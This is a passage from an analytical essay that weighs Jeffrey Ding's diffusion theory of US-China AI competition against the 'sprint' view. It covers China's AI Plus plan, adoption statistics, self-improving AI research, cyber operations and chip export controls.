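Ding's own sources support Seow here. He cites research suggesting that China's education ministry over-reported how many people finish upper secondary school. One of his sources for the slow digitisation of Chinese business is Alibaba's research institute, and Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it benefits when firms believe they are behind. He also told the Future of Life Institute about a Chinese facial-recognition system that shamed jaywalkers by displaying them on a public billboard. A survey of cities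 that use AI would have counted that system as adoption, even though it once mistook a face in a bus advertisement for a jaywalker's.

### The case that China is catching up

China's government has since adopted diffusion as an explicit goal. In August 2025 the State Council published its AI Plus plan, which aims for AI agents and a new generation of intelligent devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The plan addresses Ding's criticism that China was prioritising leading sectors. But a phone with a built-in assistant could help meet such a target as easily as a reorganised production line, and the officials responsible have an incentive to count such phones.

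Ding had doubts about such campaigns before this one began. He told ITIF that top-down diffusion works well for infrastructure such as high-speed rail, but that a government cannot simply order every company to adopt AI, especially where adoption would cost the company money. Censorship adds to the difficulty. Chinese developers must keep their models from producing politically sensitive content, and Ding told EIG that some of the rules had been very costly for them.

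Cheap, open models may help China more than the plan does. American export controls have left Chinese companies short of computing power, so many have focused on smaller models that cost less to train and run. Ding told the Future of Life Institute that Alibaba's open model was beating Meta's on many benchmarks even before DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, released the models that made it famous. A small manufacturer in an inland province can download such a model and adapt it without paying a frontier lab. The export controls were meant to slow Chinese innovation, but they may have pushed Chinese firms towards products that spread more easily.

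However, American firms can use open models too. Ding gave the example of Perplexity, an American search company that had built DeepSeek's R1 model into its service. If everyone can use the same models, the country with more people able to apply them should gain the most, which is Ding's original argument. China would gain a relative advantage only if its firms adopted open models more readily than American firms did.

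A question-and-answer article from the Harvard Kennedy School discusses DeepSeek's decision to optimise its V4 model for Huawei's Ascend chips. The two companies could build a complete system of chips, models and applications and export it to developing countries that care about price. This would give China influence abroad and reduce its dependence on American chips, a weakness that Ding's theory largely ignores. But leading-sector theory measures a country's rise by its export success, and Japan's export success did not bring it economic leadership.

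Direct figures on AI use do not show whether China lags, because they count different things. China's official internet survey found 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population. That summer, just under 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The Chinese survey counts people, including students who ask a chatbot for help with homework, while the American one counts firms. The American figure therefore misses employees who use chatbots without their firm's knowledge, and it gives a firm running one small trial the same weight as one that has redesigned its work around AI. Neither figure measures AI's effect on productivity, which decides power transitions in Ding's theory.

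### Ding's response

In March 2025 Kaiser Kuo, the host of Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, asked Ding whether China's powerful technology companies and new enthusiasm for open source might be closing its diffusion deficit. In a Future of Life Institute interview that spring, Ding still thought the deficit was real. Asked what a country strong in innovation but weak in diffusion would look like, he described highly developed coastal provinces and large cities, with a potentially widening digital divide between them and poorer regions, though he said China was trying to bridge that divide. He said China was much better at diffusion than the Soviet Union had been but still had too much central control, and that the United States still had far more universities able to train AI engineers.

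He also cited OECD research finding that new technology now reaches the leading firms of other countries sooner than it used to, but takes longer to spread from those firms to the rest of their economies. If that holds for AI, the success of DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI is a poor guide to AI use in the average Chinese or American firm.

By early 2026 Ding was more worried about the United States. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he gave the Trump administration's AI action plan some credit for recognising that slow adoption is the main bottleneck. But he compared the plan to treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out, because he thought the administration had done far more harm than good to the country's ability to spread AI over the coming decades.

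This forecast differs from the one he gave the commission in 2023, when he said that the American lead should endure and that the status quo was sometimes a defensible policy. Skills take years to build, but a government can quickly cut off part of the supply of skilled people. Ding attributes some of America's advantage over Japan to the software engineers it attracted from abroad, so if it turned such people away, it would lose one of the strengths on which he based his optimism. China could then narrow the gap without getting better at diffusion.

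## Whether the theory fits AI

In his forecast, Ding assumes that AI will spread through an economy much as electricity and computers did, over decades and with the help of many ordinary engineers. Many people in AI companies and in Washington expect faster change. They think AI will soon do AI research itself, and that the first country where this happens could pull too far ahead for its rival to catch up.

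### The sprint and the marathon

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argues that the United States is preparing for the wrong race. He says national security circles see the race as an "innovation sprint" of a few years towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. He told the South China Morning Post that these circles think the winner would gain a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage, and he quoted Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, on AGI's "God-like powers". Ding wants the country to optimise instead for a "diffusion marathon", in which the two rivals spread AI through their economies over decades, with no obvious finish line.

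Most of the paper sets out how the United States should carry out a national strategy for that marathon. Ding had already suggested some measures on ChinaTalk in 2023. He proposed training more average engineers and giving a wide range of universities and smaller businesses better access to computing power. He said discussions of a national research cloud had concentrated on high-end universities. He also warned against betting on one kind of AI. Japan's fifth-generation computing project planned for huge mainframes while the world was turning to personal computers, and in 2003 an American official saw "near biblical" potential in nanotechnology.

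The idea that AI competition is a marathon was already popular when Ding's paper appeared. Two months earlier, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had urged the United States to act like a "strategic marathoner". An article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, describes marathoners as the dominant camp and says Chinese policy arguably endorses the marathon too. Others don't choose one kind of race, including Kahl and Mitre, who count at least five in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including separate races for innovation, the economy and national security organisations.

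Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, keeps both the sprint and the marathon but judges the marathon by net benefits, the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. This usefully amends Ding's theory, in which faster adoption is always better. Ding himself supported the point when he told ChinaTalk that accidents derailed the adoption of nuclear energy, so sensible regulation of AI could help it spread.

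### How fast software spreads

Teddy Collins, formerly of DeepMind and the White House science office, raised a difficulty for the theory while co-hosting the ChinaTalk interview. Copying software costs almost nothing, and a few platforms already account for a huge share of its use. A small number of people at a few companies might therefore build something that reaches nearly everyone, which would make a country's broad base of engineers much less important.

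Ding conceded that his predictions of a multi-decade wait might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world". But he pointed to research on earlier technologies, including work by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. Scholars had found that diffusion time, which Ding measures from 1% to 50% adoption, had fallen only slightly and was still on the order of decades.

For AI, Ding relied on the 2018 Census Bureau survey, which is now out of date. The share of American firms using AI rose from under 3% then to just under 10% by the summer of 2025. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, and a standard (logistic) curve through those two figures reaches half of firms by about 2037. The climb from 1% to 50% then takes about 25 years, which is Ding's timescale. But if nearly all of the rise came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the same kind of curve reaches half of firms by about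 2030, and the climb takes only ten years. The two surveys also asked different questions. Firm-level data therefore cannot yet show whether AI is spreading at the pace of earlier technologies or more than twice as fast.

Even if AI reached 50% adoption early, that would not mean it had raised measured productivity. Factories that had installed electric group drives would have counted as adopters of electricity long before they rearranged their floors. Ding made a similar point about computers to the Future of Life Institute. He said that talk of an army of software programmers setting off an intelligence explosion would have fit in at the height of the computer revolution. Yet in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains were delayed because firms needed time to retrain people and change how they worked.

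Collins's objection is about copying a program, which is not the slow part of adopting AI. A firm can buy access to a model in minutes, but it takes longer to decide which records the model may see, who checks its work and which jobs should change. Ding accepts that AI differs hugely from electrification in how fast people can share code, since electrification needed power stations and transmission lines. He thinks AI will need new hardware too, and notes that the Chinese sources he reads pay a lot of attention to chips that could run a fairly large model on a phone or tablet.

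### AI that does AI research

AI that improves itself would break the pattern of Ding's historical cases. In April 2025, Gus Docker, the host of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, described to Ding a scenario in which a company builds a system that can do AI research. The system helps build a better version of itself, which does better research, and the cycle repeats until the company has something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. If this took only a year or two, a rival with better engineering schools would not have time to benefit from them.

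Ding said he was not a technical expert. He takes what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the outside view, predicting from similar past cases, and thinks people inside the AI companies can validly take the inside view. Earlier in the interview, he had doubted that a small lead would grow almost exponentially. He said such scenarios "make sense in Google Docs" but seem fairly unlikely when you look for empirical evidence.

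Ding also doubted that geniuses would decide the competition over AI. They had not decided the earlier industrial revolutions, when France had major inventions of its own and Germany had the best chemists. His theory is about what happens after a new idea appears, when someone still has to make it useful in industries that may not be ready for it. One country might not have all the geniuses either, since several countries developed the electric generator at about the same time.

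Finally, Ding questioned whether AGI would arrive as one all-powerful agent. He prefers Eric Drexler's model of "comprehensive AI services", in which companies build many superhuman systems for narrow tasks, like apps in an app store, and different countries lead in different ones. Docker pointed out that companies were already selling general-purpose tools. Ding replied that a manufacturer would still want a dedicated system for inspecting parts. He said his view was close to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but that he might be wrong and governments should prepare for the worst cases.

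Ding's doubts about acceleration rest on the evidence of early 2025, but his point about parallel invention would matter even if AI research sped up greatly, because a decisive lead depends on whether rivals speed up too. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind an American one. If only the American lab doubles its pace, then after a year the Chinese lab will need 18 months at its own speed to reach the American lab's current position. If both double their pace, the gap shrinks to three months.

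Faster AI research would speed up some fields more than others. Many AI experiments run entirely on computers, so a model can help test ideas as well as generate them. A new drug still needs trials on patients, and a new production line still needs equipment. AI research could therefore advance quickly while medicine and manufacturing remain in the difficult stage after invention that Ding describes.

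The sprinters are right only if the acceleration of AI research keeps compounding, stays mostly within one country, and produces power without the rest of the economy having to adapt first. If any of these conditions fails, diffusion will have time to matter. But Ding's forecast of an American advantage also requires that ordinary engineers remain both necessary and scarce.

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate, "turning its own self-replication into the crucial driver of diffusion". Ding did not address this question in his response, although it could undermine his theory's central claim. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent might be able to study a firm's records, write the software that connects its systems and teach the staff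 to use it. America's lead in universities that can train AI engineers would then matter much less.

Diffusion could still decide which country led, but chips, electricity and public consent would limit it more than skills would. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's main host, worried that legislators or whole industries might block the technology if change came too fast. AI that spread itself by replacing workers would make such a block more likely.

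### Cyber operations and armed forces

A brief lead could also matter if it gave one country a decisive weapon. Ding told the Future of Life Institute that well-informed American policymakers often have this in mind when they talk about a sprint. They imagine AI becoming good enough at hacking for the leading country to automate its cyber operations and completely disable its adversary.

Ding's answer relies on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The most important systems are usually air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, so an attacker needs someone on site to plug in a USB drive. The security scholar Rebecca Slayton worked out what Stuxnet cost, and according to Ding she found that writing the software was a very small part of the cost compared with intelligence and analysis. The attackers also had to build a replica of the centrifuge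 site, so AI that wrote the code for free would have saved them little.

This is convincing for a target like a nuclear plant. But a country's hospitals, ports and payment systems depend on connected networks, and an attacker could do a lot of damage without crossing an air gap. Ding adds that AI will help defenders find their own weaknesses, and cites work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe as showing that more resources on both sides favour the defence. But in the simple models in their paper, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), extra investment favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough. Attackers could therefore have the advantage at first, and a short lead would matter most during that period.

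Robert Atkinson of ITIF raised a more traditional concern about military power. He said a country could use AI to achieve the highest productivity in the world, with superb garbage collection and insurance, and still lose a war miserably because it could not make drones and missiles. He sees this as a reason to support leading sectors as well as diffusion.

Ding agreed that the United States should not abandon leading-sector innovation, and expected military research to attract plenty of money anyway. He drew on a paper he wrote with Dafoe about electricity and military competition. In the late nineteenth century, people speculated about electric rays that would sweep whole battlefields. Electricity instead affected warfare through coastal defences, communications, transport and logistics. Ding expects AI to affect it in a similar way, so he thinks much will depend on whether an ordinary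 army intelligence unit can use a new technique well.

This is a good reply to people who expect an AI superweapon, but Atkinson was talking about factories. An army that uses AI well in every unit still runs out of missiles if nobody can make more. A better answer is in Ding's history, where interchangeable manufacture gave America broad industrial strength. Ding told the Future of Life Institute that the country later used its economic power as an arsenal in both world wars.

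That answer depends on having time to convert factories. Schneider suggested to Ding that a leader who expected to lose a long contest might start a war to cut it short, and Ding said this fitted his own understanding. A challenger who believed the diffusion theory and expected to lose would have a reason to fight early, when existing weapons stocks matter most.

### Leaks, chips and students

Ding's disagreement with the sprinters bears on what the United States tries to keep from China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how belief in a race to AGI led Washington to use advanced chips as a chokepoint. Ding thinks American policymakers are fixated on stopping cutting-edge innovations from leaking. He told ChinaTalk that general-purpose technologies differ from pharmaceutical secrets. A country gains from these technologies by using them widely, so a monopoly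 on the original idea is hard to keep and worth less than it seems.

Defenders of chip controls have a strong reply, which is that governments can restrict chips more easily than ideas. Methods can spread through published papers, but only a handful of companies make advanced chips, and a government can restrict their sales. Controls could slow adoption as well as research, because firms need computing power whenever they use a model. With fewer chips, China can train fewer advanced models and serve fewer factories and offices. Ding's own views support much of this argument. He wants smaller American firms to have more computing power because it would help AI spread, and he calls access to it the key difference between the United States and China.

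Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the news site ChinaTechNews, says that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military despite export controls. That is about 1.5% of the four American companies' planned spending for 2026, but more than half of Alibaba's average planned spending per year.

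China also faces constraints other than chips. War on the Rocks mentions reports that many of China's AI data centres stand unused. If so, some Chinese firms lack a reason or the ability to use the computing power China already has, as Ding's theory would predict.

The value of the controls therefore depends partly on the argument about self-improvement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, puts self-improving AI at the center of the American debate over whether to bargain with China about the controls or enforce them strictly. If AI research compounds, even a temporary shortage of chips could leave China permanently behind. Otherwise, the controls slow Chinese adoption for a while and give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. The controls would not help an American manufacturer use AI, which is why CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About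 the AI Adoption Gap* argues that the United States must increase adoption while continuing to expand supply.

Ding's case is stronger on the movement of people. He accepts that researchers who return to China help it keep up with the frontier and spread what they have learned. But he told ChinaTalk that many Chinese researchers stay in the United States, so open movement arguably helps America more. His work with Matt Sheehan on Microsoft's research lab in Beijing found that many of the Chinese students who trained there went to the United States to study or work, while many others stayed and started companies in China.

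Someone who sees AI competition as a sprint could answer that one researcher who takes a crucial method back to China matters more than a thousand average engineers who stay in the United States. That would justify protecting a few secrets at the leading labs, and perhaps screening the people who work on them, but not turning away students who mostly learn published methods and go on to apply them in American firms. The case for chip controls doesn't require turning these students away either, since the United States can refuse to sell chips to China and still admit Chinese students.
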